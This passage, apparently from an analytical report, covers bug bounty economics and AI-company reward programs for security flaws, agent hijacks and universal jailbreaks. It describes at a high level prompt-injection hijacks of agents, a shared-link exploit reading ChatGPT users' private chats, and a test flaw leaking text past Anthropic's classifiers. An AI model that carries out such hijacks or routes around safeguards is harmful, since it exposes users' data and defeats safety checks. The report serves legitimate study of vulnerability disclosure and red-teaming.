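A finder's returns also fall as she keeps working on one program. Maillart and colleagues multiplied how often finders reached their kth bug in a program by how much they had earned by then. The product falls as k^−0.45, so at the tenth bug it is about 35% of its value at the first. Later bugs earn higher rewards, but the odds of finding another one fall faster than the rewards rise. When bugs are counted across all programs, the same measure rises slightly, as k^0.19. A finder therefore does better by moving between programs, and especially to new ones, because weekly discoveries in a typical program fall to about 40% of their initial level by the tenth week.

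Maillart and colleagues also found that each program launched in a given month was associated with about one fewer report to an existing program. Sridhar and Ng used data on both private and public programs and found no statistically significant effect. They point out that companies may join a platform because its other customers are already getting many reports, and they tried to correct for this by using the number of recent public data breaches to predict new sign-ups. Their finding is reassuring for vendors, but it comes from years when HackerOne was recruiting finders quickly.

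### How much a higher reward buys

Economists measure how supply responds to price with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in supply divided by the percentage change in price. With an elasticity of 0.2, doubling rewards brings roughly 20% more reports.

Sridhar and Ng estimated that raising bounties by 10% would bring the median program 1% to 2% more valid reports, an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2. They used more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programs from August 2014 to January 2020, covering over 50,000 valid reports. The median program received four valid reports a month, and by their estimate doubling its bounties would add about half a report a month. They concluded that finders act largely for reasons other than money, which favors small companies that can't pay much.

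That conclusion is too strong for the data. Their model does not include bug severity, and they say the true elasticity is probably higher. If severe bugs are both rarer and better paid, a program that pays well for a few of them will seem to have gotten little for its money. HackerOne staff told them that beginners care least about price, while the best finders, who have more choices, care more.

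Google's reward increase of July 2024 was a better test. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google's own researchers, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after. It covered 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 finders. The average payment per bug rose 177%, from about $1,500 to $4,200, while the number of bugs rose 37%, from 35 to 48 a month. That again gives an elasticity of about 0.2. The number of bugs rose 11% in two Google programs that kept their posted rewards the same.

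The total doesn't show how much the response varied by type of bug. Higher pay seems to have brought in more reports of severe bugs of all kinds, and by far the largest response was for bugs in Google's most sensitive systems. The maximum reward for those bugs rose from $31,337 to $101,010, and reports of them went from roughly one every three months to more than three a month, an elasticity of 7.2. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.2 to 32.4, because there were so few of these bugs to begin with. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good had an elasticity of 1.3, with a confidence interval that starts at 0.4. Across all systems, reports of bugs that reviewers rated high or critical in severity rose by 55%, from about 10 to 15 a month, but the average payment for them more than tripled, so their elasticity was only 0.24.

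The number of newcomers per month hardly changed. Part of the gain came from a small group of unusually productive newcomers, and part from existing participants who turned to more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of finder. Incidental finders come across a bug while using a product and report it if the reward is worth the trouble. Professionals choose where to search based on the reward. In the formula, a larger R changes little for an incidental finder because she has almost no search cost to recover, whereas a professional commits C before she knows whether there is anything to find.

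Other things could explain some of the rise. The study found no major price change at competing programs during those months, but its check could not cover every program or broker. If bugs in Google's cloud products are left out, the total no longer rises, but the number of top-tier bugs still does.

A vendor can also change C, and platforms have recently been raising it. To keep out junk reports, many of them written by AI, some platforms now demand a working demonstration, a deposit, or a record of valid reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) adds such requirements to Gal-Or and colleagues' model. They burden finders but not attackers, who never file a report. In the paper's main calculation, the pool of experts falls from about 26 to 9. A vendor that spends almost nothing on sorting reports ends up worse off, because attackers more often find flaws first,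 while a vendor with a heavy sorting burden gains. The point at which a vendor starts to gain depends on quantities that exist only in the model, but the result gives companies with the most to lose from a break-in a reason to be wary of strict entry rules.

In one of their examples, the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, and triagers closed the reports without payment because there was no proof that the keys could be exploited. Getting that proof would have meant using the keys in an actual attack, so GitGuardian could have raised q only by accepting a much larger L.

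### The outside market for exploits

Exploit brokers tend to pay orders of magnitude more than bounty programs, as Wang and colleagues note, but only for a much narrower selection of bugs. Most finders therefore never have to choose between the two. For someone who can take over a popular phone without the owner touching it, a $100,000 bounty is much less attractive than a 50% chance of getting $1 million from a broker.

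Criminals buy a wider range of exploits. Oyama and colleagues cite research in which underground prices for exploits were comparable to legitimate bounties or higher, but the exploits on offer changed slowly. They infer that an attacker would gain little by switching to bounties. A finder considering a move from bounties to criminal markets has to discount the price for the risk of arrest or nonpayment.

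It is hard to observe whether finders sell bugs instead of reporting them. Sridhar and Ng report that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in other sectors, and retailers 1.4 fewer. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, had suggested to them that finders consider what a bug would earn elsewhere, and a stolen bank account is easier to turn into money than a stolen social media login. Another possible explanation is that banks have fewer bugs because they spend more on security. The article is also inconsistent about whether the difference is statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that finders are selling bugs.

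Gal-Or and colleagues cannot settle this either, because they assume that an ethical finder never becomes a criminal. In their model, a larger bounty makes honest finders search harder, so attackers are less often first to find a flaw. It can do this without matching the attackers' gains. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* also argues that the market is "not controlled by price alone", and that paying for better bug-finding tools reduces attackers' stock of unknown vulnerabilities more efficiently. HackerOne sells bounty services, so it had no commercial reason to play down rewards.

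*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which studied Chrome and Firefox, argues that a report's value to the vendor depends partly on whether an attacker would have found the bug before the vendor's own staff found and patched it. Price lists based on severity alone don't account for this, though a severe bug that nobody else would find for ten years may be worth less than a moderate one that criminals would find next week.

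### How AI flaws change the calculation

All these estimates come from ordinary software. Several terms look different for AI flaws, and they don't all push the same way.

Looking for a jailbreak can be very cheap, because anyone who can type can do it without reading code or setting up a test server. Suppose an attempt costs $20 of someone's time and the reward is $5,000. People would keep joining until 250 were looking, when each would have a 0.4% chance of being first. Cheap search thus lowers both C and q. Some AI flaws take more work to demonstrate. To show that a planted email takes over an agent, someone has to set up accounts and repeat the attack many times, and OpenAI's rules require it to work at least half the time.

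Whether a report counts as a duplicate is also much less clear. Google treats software bugs as duplicates when they come from the same underlying problem, which usually means the same faulty code. Nobody may be able to tell whether two jailbreaks with different wording exploit the same weakness in a model's training. A vendor that defined the underlying problem broadly enough could call every prompt injection a duplicate of the first, while one that defined it narrowly would pay for paraphrases. A finder who can't predict which definition the triager will use has to lower her estimate of q.

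Few vendors' policies mention jailbreaks, and the resulting uncertainty about scope lowers a finder's expected reward further. If the finder in the worked example puts the chance that her finding is in scope at 20% instead of 70%, q falls from about 0.4 to 0.11 and her expected reward falls from $2,000 to about $560. A vendor could remove much of this uncertainty by answering a short question about scope before she does the work.

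Publishing at once becomes more attractive with a jailbreak, because readers can see from a screenshot what the model wrote and try the prompt themselves. Where jailbreaks are out of scope, a finder also gives up no reward by publishing. In the worked example with q at zero, reporting a flaw she already has is worth $150, while publishing it is worth $900. The vendor can narrow that gap without paying anything, by crediting the finder and letting her publish after a set date. OpenAI's 2023 ban on publishing widened the gap by taking away part of V.

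A public post does give every vendor the information at once, which matters when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. In principle, the overlap should also encourage private reporting, because the finder searches once and can collect several rewards. If three vendors each offered the terms in the worked example, and she counted the gain in reputation only once, the project would be worth $3,700 instead of $400. If only one of them pays, telling each of the others costs her $350 in writing and risk and earns her nothing. She will probably report only to the one that pays, leaving the others' users exposed.

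An AI flaw may be harder to sell than a phone exploit. The vendor usually runs the model on its own servers, so it can see an attack in use and block it for everyone. Buyers can also find many jailbreaks for free. A reliable way to hijack agents that read company email would be easier to sell, since it would give criminals the same access as a conventional break-in.

### Waiting for a better price

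A finder might keep a flaw to herself because she expects a larger reward later. Maillart and colleagues discuss an auction in which the reward starts at R₀ and rises by a fixed amount ε each day until someone reports the bug. The increase is meant to compensate for bugs getting harder to find, but it also gives finders a reason to wait.

Their protection against waiting is the rule that only the first report earns anything. Suppose that the chance of someone else reporting the bug on any given day is a small constant, λ. A finder who waits t days then has a chance of about e^(−λt) of still being first, so she can expect

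e^(−λt) × (R₀ + εt).

This is largest at t = 1/λ − R₀/ε. If that number is negative, she should report at once. With a starting reward of $5,000 that rises by $50 a day, and a rival who turns up every 50 days on average, t is 50 − 100 = −50 days, so she should not wait. If rivals turn up only every 200 days on average, she should wait 100 days, which leaves users exposed throughout. The competition among finders that wastes so much effort on easy bugs therefore also discourages hoarding, but it does little to protect users from obscure bugs that few others would find.

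Few programs raise rewards on a schedule, but finders know that vendors sometimes increase them, run bonus periods or open new programs, which gives finders an incentive to delay reporting. Someone who held a top-tier Google bug until July 2024 could have tripled her maximum reward. Wang and colleagues did not test whether finders had held bugs back. The number of bugs stayed up into 2025. A one-time release of saved bugs would not explain that, but the spread of AI bug-hunting tools and new Google products might. A vendor can remove the incentive to wait by also applying an increase to reports it has recently received.

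Flaws in AI models may also become unusable sooner. A new version of the model can break a jailbreak by accident, which gives its finder another reason to report it promptly. But a large prize in a contest with a fixed opening date gives finders a reason to hold a good jailbreak until then.

Paying per report also encourages finders to split one flaw into several reports. Programs usually address this by paying once for each underlying problem, which works when a triager can identify the faulty line of code but much less well when the only evidence is a set of similar prompts.

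A company with a bounty may be tempted to release a product sooner because it feels safe doing so. Gal-Or and colleagues predict this in their basic model, since the program makes an extra week of testing before release less valuable. They warn against treating the prediction as advice, because an early release makes sense only if the company can check reports and repair the product quickly. They also regard a bounty as an addition to the company's own testing. AI models can be slow to repair, and if the company can't quickly protect users in the meantime, a bounty is a poor reason to test a model less before release.

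## What AI companies pay for security and agent flaws

A company that can't fix a model quickly can still pay people to report its flaws. The large AI companies publish price lists for reports of security flaws and hijacked agents, with top rewards ranging from $7,500 to $172,000. Most of the payments that outsiders can trace are far smaller, often a few hundred dollars.

### Posted rewards

The table leaves out prizes for universal jailbreaks, which companies offer under separate rules. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and the API lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

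| Program and date of terms | What earns money | Posted reward | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security, November 2026 | Flaws that expose data, accounts or systems in ChatGPT, Codex, the API and other products | Up to $30,000 for critical flaws and $100,000 for exceptional ones, before bonuses | OpenAI rates the severity; a reliable demonstration earns extra |
| OpenAI Safety, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account restrictions | $250 to $7,500 | Reproducible, fixable, tested only on the finder's own accounts |
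| Google AI, October 2025 | Hijacked AI products that take harmful actions or leak data, help with phishing, model theft | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | AI is an integral part of the flaw; the finder has verified it |
| Microsoft Copilot, 2025 | Security flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants | $250 to $30,000 | Reproducible, of at least moderate severity |

OpenAI's Safety program pays its $7,500 maximum only for severe, consistently reproducible flaws reported with clear steps for dealing with them, according to SecurityWeek, and OpenAI still decides the amount. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the company as saying it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". The requirement to include steps for dealing with the flaw is hard on outsiders. Someone who hijacks an agent with a calendar invitation can suggest that the agent ask before it sends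 mail, but she can't know whether OpenAI has already tried this and found that users always click yes.

Google's rewards depend on the product as well as the harm. If planted text can make an AI product change a victim's account or data, the finder can earn up to $20,000 for a flagship product, such as Search or Gemini, and up to $15,000 for one in the standard tier. For flaws that let an attacker steal sensitive data, SecurityWeek gives a maximum of $15,000 in both tiers and $10,000 for other products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* says that bonuses can raise the top payment from $20,000 to $30,000. A finder with an attack that might work on several Google products therefore has a financial reason to test the flagships first.

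Microsoft's figures may soon be out of date, because it changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor that Piao and colleagues studied, mainly revising its prices and its criteria for rating reports. Under Meta's own rules for valuing AI flaws, it may reduce a reward if an attack gives only limited internal access, or if the exposed material was meant to be open to automated copying.

Anthropic opened its security bounty to the public in May 2026. The program covers ordinary security flaws and is separate from the company's jailbreak bounty.

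### How OpenAI computes a reward

OpenAI announced its current scheme for security flaws on November 2, 2026. The reward is a base amount multiplied by up to three bonuses:

reward = base × report quality × loyalty × campaign

Suppose an attacker can take over a ChatGPT account when the victim clicks one link. OpenAI rates the flaw's severity as medium, high, critical or exceptional. If it chooses critical, the base reward can reach $30,000, because ChatGPT is one of the company's core products. A high-quality report earns 15% more, for a total of up to $34,500.

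The loyalty program has five tiers. A finder in the top tier, called 31337 (another hacker spelling of "elite"), gets a further 15%, which brings the reward to $39,675. OpenAI also runs short campaigns for newly launched features. If the flaw is in one of those features, the campaign adds 30%, which brings the reward to $51,577.50.

Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the multipliers for quality and campaigns. The one for loyalty follows from its total for an exceptional flaw, since

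$100,000 × 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.30 = $171,925.

This is the source of the widely reported $172,000. The base maximum for exceptional flaws did not change in November and is still $100,000. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) introduced that maximum, up from $20,000.

The one-click takeover is OpenAI's own example. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, and adds that these amounts are illustrations, not actual payments. The reward would rise nearly eightfold only with every bonus at its highest level. Without bonuses, it would rise about 4.6-fold. That is close to the general increase, as Help Net Security reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

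The bonuses are percentages, so they add little to the rewards for small bugs. A high-quality report adds $4,500 to a $30,000 reward but only $75 to a $500 one, which may not cover the extra hour it takes to write. The loyalty bonus gives people a reason to stay with OpenAI, but 15% is small compared with the decline in returns that Maillart and colleagues measured for finders who stay with one program. The campaign bonus encourages people to test new features, where they are likely to find more bugs.

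An earlier OpenAI campaign had a different target. From March 26 to April 30, 2025, the company doubled its bounty range for some access-control flaws, the same type as the invoice bug, from $200–$6,500 to $400–$13,000, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI's Top Bug Bounty Skyrockets To $100K For Security Vulnerabilities* (2025).

### A $5,000 payment just before the increase

On October 18, 2026, two weeks before the new scheme, the security company Parameter reported a flaw much like OpenAI's example. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) explains that ChatGPT displayed formulas with MathLive, a third-party software component whose on-screen keyboard accepted messages from other browser windows without properly checking where they came from. Parameter built a shared conversation that used this mistake to run code in the session of anyone who opened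 the link. The code could read the victim's private chats, send them to an outside server and act from the victim's account.

At first, the victim had to open the link and press a preview button. Parameter then found a version that required only opening the link. OpenAI reproduced the attack, raised its priority from P2 to P1 on October 21, and blocked it on the web versions of ChatGPT by October 26. OpenAI paid $5,000, which the developer Simon Willison thought might be low for a flaw with such reach.

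Parameter may receive more, because OpenAI promised to pay the difference on bounties awarded in the 30 days before the announcement if the new ranges would have given more. The calculation includes the base and the loyalty bonus, but not the other two bonuses. Before any loyalty bonus, OpenAI would owe Parameter another $25,000 if it rates the flaw critical and grants the maximum base, or $95,000 if it rates the flaw exceptional and grants the maximum base.

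That choice of rating can add up to $70,000 to the reward, while the three bonuses together add at most $21,577 for a critical flaw. Punto Informatico gives a flaw that exposes users' messages as an example of an exceptional flaw, so one could argue that Parameter's attack deserves the higher rating. A finder can improve her demonstration and plan around a campaign, but the largest part of her reward depends on how OpenAI rates the flaw after she has done the work.

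The back payment also reduces the incentive to delay reporting a flaw until rewards rise. Someone who reported in October gets the same base reward as someone who waited until November. OpenAI applies the new ranges to older reports that have not yet received a bounty. The back payment doesn't cover a finder whom OpenAI paid in September, because her award falls outside the 30 days.

### Whether agent flaws earn less

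Parameter's attack relied on a mistake in ordinary code. Suppose another finder obtains the same private chats by planting an instruction that a ChatGPT agent follows. OpenAI lists that attack under its Safety program, which pays at most $7,500 under the March 2026 terms, a quarter of the highest base reward for a critical security flaw.

OpenAI can move a report from one program to the other, so the finder might still get the higher reward, but she can't count on that when deciding whether to start the work. Google handles the overlap better because it has separate reward tables for abuse and security, and a single panel pays the highest amount that either allows.

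Vendors have reasons to pay less for some agent hijacks. A hijack may take an afternoon to find, while an attack through a web component may take weeks, and the vendor may get less from the report if it can only make the hijack rarer. But some hijacks take a long time to make reliable, and some depend on a missing permission check that engineers can add in a day. Paying by damage and then adjusting for the quality of the evidence would handle these differences better than a low ceiling for the whole category.

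OpenAI's two prices are not typical of the industry. Of the 33 programs with public rewards for AI flaws in Piao and colleagues' sample, 20 use a single price list for AI flaws and ordinary flaws. Nine pay more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of comparable severity, and four pay less. Piao and colleagues suggest that these four may consider AI flaws less harmful or easier to find.

The nine vendors with higher prices often class their AI products as "core assets", so they may be paying more because the product is important, not because of anything peculiar to AI. A vendor that depends on its chatbot would presumably also pay well for a conventional leak from it. Even these nine pay no more for AI flaws than for the worst conventional ones.

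A vendor that uses one price list for coding errors and prompt attacks may still pay different amounts for the same harm, because payment depends on the severity rating. It might rate mailbox theft as critical when the attacker exploits a coding error but as medium when the attacker uses a prompt. The study compares posted prices, so it can't detect this.

Google still pays far less for agent flaws than for the most expensive software flaws. An attack that takes over a Pixel phone, including its security chip, without any action by the owner can earn up to $1.5 million if it keeps control of the device, and up to $750,000 if it doesn't. A full attack on the Chrome browser can earn $250,000, and up to $250,128 more if it also defeats a particular memory protection, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* (2026). Google's $30,000 maximum for AI products is 2% of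 the top Pixel reward.

Harm explains only part of this difference, since someone whose AI assistant leaks her email may suffer as much as someone whose phone is compromised. Very few people can build the phone attack, and exploit brokers compete to buy it. Google said in 2026 that it was prioritizing kinds of flaws that AI tools struggle to find, and it ended some extra rewards for simpler Chrome flaws. If automated tools become good at finding prompt injections, rewards for those would come under pressure for the same reason.

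### What finders have received

Bounty platforms publish a few running figures for each program. These provide a record of OpenAI's payments over three years, though with long gaps.

| Date | OpenAI program | Flaws rewarded so far | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023, first day | Security | 14 | $1,287.50 |
| Mid-June 2023 | Security | 50 | About $786 |
| Late March 2026 | Security | 417 | $590.95 over the previous three months |
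| Late March 2026 | Safety | 2 | $500 |
| Mid-2026 | Safety | 6 | $250 over the previous three months |

The first-day average was much higher than most of the payments. *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (Pringle, 2023) reports that most were between $200 and $300, but one was $6,500. If the average covers all 14 flaws, OpenAI paid $18,025 in total, more than a third of it for that one report. Without that report, the average would be about $887.

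The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* reported an average payment of $786 per flaw for the 50 flaws accepted by mid-June. That comes to about $39,300, or less than $9 for each of the more than 4,500 people who had signed up. Many of them surely never searched, but the average covers only successful reports, so it doesn't reflect the hours that everyone else spent.

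The March 2026 figure comes from Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. A typical finder may not have received the average of about $591. For example, nineteen payments of $280 and one of $6,500 would give the same average. The average may fall because the company pays less for equivalent bugs, or because finders have already reported the worst bugs and are now reporting less serious ones. Outsiders would need the number of payments at each level of severity to distinguish these explanations.

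The average of $590.95 means that nobody can have received $100,000 through the platform in those three months, although that ceiling had been in place for a year. If OpenAI had paid one $100,000 reward and the $200 minimum from its earlier terms for everything else, it would have had to reward at least 256 flaws to bring the average that low. It had rewarded only about 208 in the preceding year.

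The number of rewarded flaws grew faster after OpenAI introduced that ceiling. OpenAI had rewarded 209 by March 2025, nearly two years after the program began, according to Abdullahi in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. A year later the total was 409, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The monthly rate nearly doubled, from about nine to about 17. The higher ceiling may have helped, but OpenAI also released more products that year, and better AI tools made it easier to look for bugs. Most payments were small, so the top reward alone probably attracted few finders.

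The Safety program's figures are even smaller. Its first two rewards averaged $500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports six rewards by mid-2026 and a three-month average of $250. Since $250 is the program's minimum, every reward in those three months must have been that amount. If the four later rewards were all $250, the program had paid about $2,000 in total, less than a third of its maximum for a single report.

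According to the forum post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it is also possible that few people knew of the program or that OpenAI interpreted the rules narrowly to save money. The published numbers are consistent with all three explanations. The program's rules could also explain the numbers, since they exclude jailbreaks and require hijacks to work at least half the time. Knowing how many reports were rejected, and why, would help distinguish these explanations. Hundreds of good hijacks rejected for working only 30% of the time would suggest that the threshold was the problem, whereas almost no reports would suggest that the reward was too low or the program poorly publicized.

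For Anthropic, the available figure is a total, reported as $550,835 in May 2026. This doesn't show how much a finder can expect, because it would cover about 930 payments at OpenAI's March 2026 average or 22 payments of $25,000. The program had only just opened to the public, so most of the money presumably went to finders Anthropic had invited.

If OpenAI had paid its latest average for each of the 417 flaws it has rewarded, its total would have been about $246,000, less than half of Anthropic's. This estimate is too rough to show which company pays better, because the average covers only three months and a few large payments in the other 33 months would change the total considerably.

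Google paid a record $17.1 million in bug bounties in 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*. That total covers all its programs, including those for phones and browsers, so it doesn't show how much Google paid for reports of AI flaws.

More detailed records should appear in 2027. Google says in *Expanding Transparency* that it will automatically publish reports submitted to its main bounty program on or after December 1, 2026, if they earn $10,000 or more, with exceptions for special events and grants. Finders will be able to see what kinds of flaws earn that much and how much evidence the reports contained. The published reports will not be typical, because the many that earn less will not be among them.

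### Buyers other than the vendor

Some organizations pay for reports of flaws in AI systems they did not make. Mozilla launched 0DIN in 2024, offering up to $15,000 for flaws in various companies' AI models, including jailbreaks and prompt injections that a vendor's own program might reject. Like the Zero Day Initiative, Mozilla pays the finder and gives the vendor the report for free. Mozilla can then use what it has learned in security services for companies that depend on those models.

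Huntr pays for flaws in open-source AI software, whose maintainers often have no money for bounties. This is one answer to the 2018 report's question of who would pay where no vendor would. The security company Protect AI took over huntr in 2023, and the larger security company Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. Huntr also pays for flaws in the file formats that people use to share trained models, because a malicious file can run an attacker's code on the computer that opens it. Maintainers get the details privately and have time to fix the flaw before publication. The company that pays can update its own scanning products to detect the attack.

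An AI vendor pays to learn about flaws it can fix in its own product. A company that sells protection gains more from learning about an attack that works on many models, because more of its customers are exposed to it. It can also sell a filter for the attack even if nobody knows how to repair the models. A jailbreak that earns nothing under OpenAI's rules may therefore earn several thousand dollars elsewhere.

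Before she sends the details, a finder needs to know what rights she is giving up. If she sells exclusive rights, she can't also claim the vendor's bounty or publish when she likes. If she only lets the buyer use her report, she may keep both options, although the vendor could treat her own submission as a duplicate of the buyer's. The Zero Day Initiative lets finders decline an offer and go elsewhere, but that right protects her less when she is selling a jailbreak. A jailbreak may be a single paragraph of text, and the buyer has to read it before deciding what it is worth.

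In these cases the vendor has no agreement with the finder and may not want the report. If it considers jailbreaks out of scope, it can leave the flaw unfixed even after 0DIN has paid for it. 0DIN's customers may then have a filter against the attack that the vendor's other users lack.

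## Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for some jailbreaks of their own models. They want universal jailbreaks on subjects where a good answer could help someone build a weapon, and they accept entries only from people they have vetted. The top reward is $35,000 at Anthropic and $50,000 at OpenAI.

### How the test works

A finder applies with a short account of her experience. If the company accepts her, she signs a nondisclosure agreement and receives a list of questions that the model is supposed to refuse. Anthropic also gives her free access to a test model with the same safeguards as its most advanced public one. She then tries to find one method that gets detailed answers to the whole list.

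*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic graded answers in its first large program of this kind. The company put each question to a version of the model that it had not trained to refuse, and used the answers to build a rubric listing the information a full answer contains. Another model scored the finder's answers against the rubric. An answer counted if it earned at least half of the unrestricted model's average score on that question. The reward rose with the number of questions the finder got answered.

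This procedure removes much of the difficulty of handling jailbreaks in an ordinary bounty. If a finder claims that one method gets at least half-complete answers to all ten questions, the vendor can check by running the method again. A complaint that a chatbot gives out dangerous information is vaguer and harder to check. The finder also knows the subject and the target before she starts, so she can estimate her chance of being paid more accurately. The vendor doesn't have to pay the full reward for a trick that works on only one question.

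The companies ask for the whole list because they expect that an amateur would need correct, specific help with many steps of a scientific process and could not tell a good answer from a bad one. Sharma and colleagues give a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. A real attacker could also improve her odds by retrying a failed step or switching to another jailbreak.

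### What the companies have offered

In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Participants attacked safeguards that the company had not yet released. Anthropic raised the maximum to $25,000 for the next round, in May 2025. That summer, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI companies and listed a bounty for universal jailbreaks only for Anthropic.

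Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* ties the 2025 round to the company's AI Safety Level 3 standard, a set of protections for models that might help people make such weapons. The bounty therefore served both to find flaws and to produce evidence about whether the safeguards were good enough for release.

The current terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) raise the maximum bounty to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The program now runs continuously and covers safeguards already in use, but its questions are only about biology.

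OpenAI's rules have been stricter. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got all five biology questions answered from a new chat without triggering the company's moderation. Only jailbreaks of the desktop version of Codex counted. A second finder with an equally good jailbreak could receive only a discretionary award.

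In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private program and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. OpenAI was still offering the main prize for GPT-5.5 eleven weeks after the contest opened, which suggests nobody had won it. OpenAI did not say in the July announcement whether only the first success earns the $50,000.

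### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

The most detailed results come from the $15,000 program. Finders attacked a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, extra models that check the inputs and outputs of Anthropic's chatbot Claude and block dangerous material. Anthropic trained them on examples it generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Of these, 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and self-reports that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task over two months, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They say the estimate may be too high.

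None of the 113 reports got all ten questions answered, even at the half-detail threshold, and nine got more than six. When answers had to match the unrestricted model's level of detail, no report got more than five answered, and no participant got more than six across all their reports. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a different choice of ten questions could have changed the result considerably.

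Even the better scores probably overstate what the finders achieved. The most successful reports relied mainly on weaknesses in the rubric, which did not reliably distinguish harmless background from instructions someone could act on.

One reported attack seemed to have beaten the whole set. After the classifier flagged an answer as harmful, a mistake in the test system still let through up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a universal jailbreak, because the classifier itself had worked. That rule is fair for a paper about classifiers, but an attacker gets the same text whichever part of the system fails.

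Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 to participants for filling in surveys about their hours. That comes to about $20 per estimated hour, or $520 per active participant. The company also learned that its prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%, but the participants had not attacked that version.

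In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak its new security system in a week-long demonstration that used eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no money at first. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all* quotes a user who complained that the community was doing the company's work for free. On the third day Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

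According to an update to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal, one borderline and two not universal. It paid the four winners $55,000 in all, $25,000 more than it had promised.

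The open test produced a universal jailbreak in a week, while vetted finders in the closed program had produced none in two months. This doesn't show that open entry works better, because the two groups had different questions and the prototype in the closed program was exceptionally prone to refusing.

### What a fruitless search implies

When nobody finds a universal jailbreak in H hours, a company can put a limit on how easy it is to find one. Suppose that finders succeed at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that one hour's result does not affect the next. The chance of no success in H hours is

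e^(−λH).

The chance of finding nothing is 5% when λH is ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate λ is about 3/H. If the true rate were higher, a search of length H would have less than a 5% chance of finding nothing.

For 4,720 hours, the bound is one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. At the ends of the confidence interval, it is one per 1,080 hours and one per 2,470 hours. If the report that exploited the mistake in the test system counts as a success, the bound becomes 4.74/H, or about one per 1,000 hours.

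These are ceilings, and the true rate could be far lower. But a ceiling this high is not reassuring for a product with millions of users. If 10,000 people each tried for an hour, they would find about six universal jailbreaks at the ceiling rate. To lower the ceiling to one per 100,000 hours, a company would need 300,000 hours of testing without a success, which is a year's full-time work for about 150 people.

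The formula also shows that the results of the two tests are consistent. The public found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the true rate had been the same in the closed program, 4,720 hours of searching would still have turned up nothing 28% of the time.

Differences in skill make the bound less reliable, because the formula counts a beginner's hour the same as an expert's. Suppose that only 5% of the 4,720 hours came from people able to find a universal jailbreak. Those people searched for 236 hours, so the bound for people like them is one jailbreak per 79 hours. At that rate, two of them working full-time could find one in a week.

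The inference is uncertain in both directions because bounty hunters and criminals work under different conditions. The finders in the closed program had a description of the system. After a first submission, they learned which answers had passed and could try once more. In the public demonstration, people could see their progress through an automatic grader, and Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week. A criminal would have to test an answer by following it, while the company could investigate her account and update its defenses. On the other hand, she might have more time and money than a bounty hunter. Finders could also collect their reward for answers half as detailed as the unrestricted model's, so they had little reason to look for a stronger jailbreak.

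The assumption of a constant rate is the hardest to defend. If four successes fell at random over seven equally busy days, the chance that all four would come in the last two days is (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. The delay is understandable, since people had to work through eight questions and the prizes were introduced partway through the week. The rate evidently rose as people practiced, and a test that ended after five days would have recorded no successes. New methods, including ones nobody had thought of during the test, can raise the rate again later.

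When the safeguards change, hours spent attacking the old version also can't simply be added to the total. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the prototype that finders attacked for over 1,700 hours, with operational support from HackerOne. No attack got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. The resulting upper bound is one universal jailbreak per 570 hours, which is looser than the prototype's, although the newer system may well be stronger.

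### The jailbreak report behind the Fable 5 suspension

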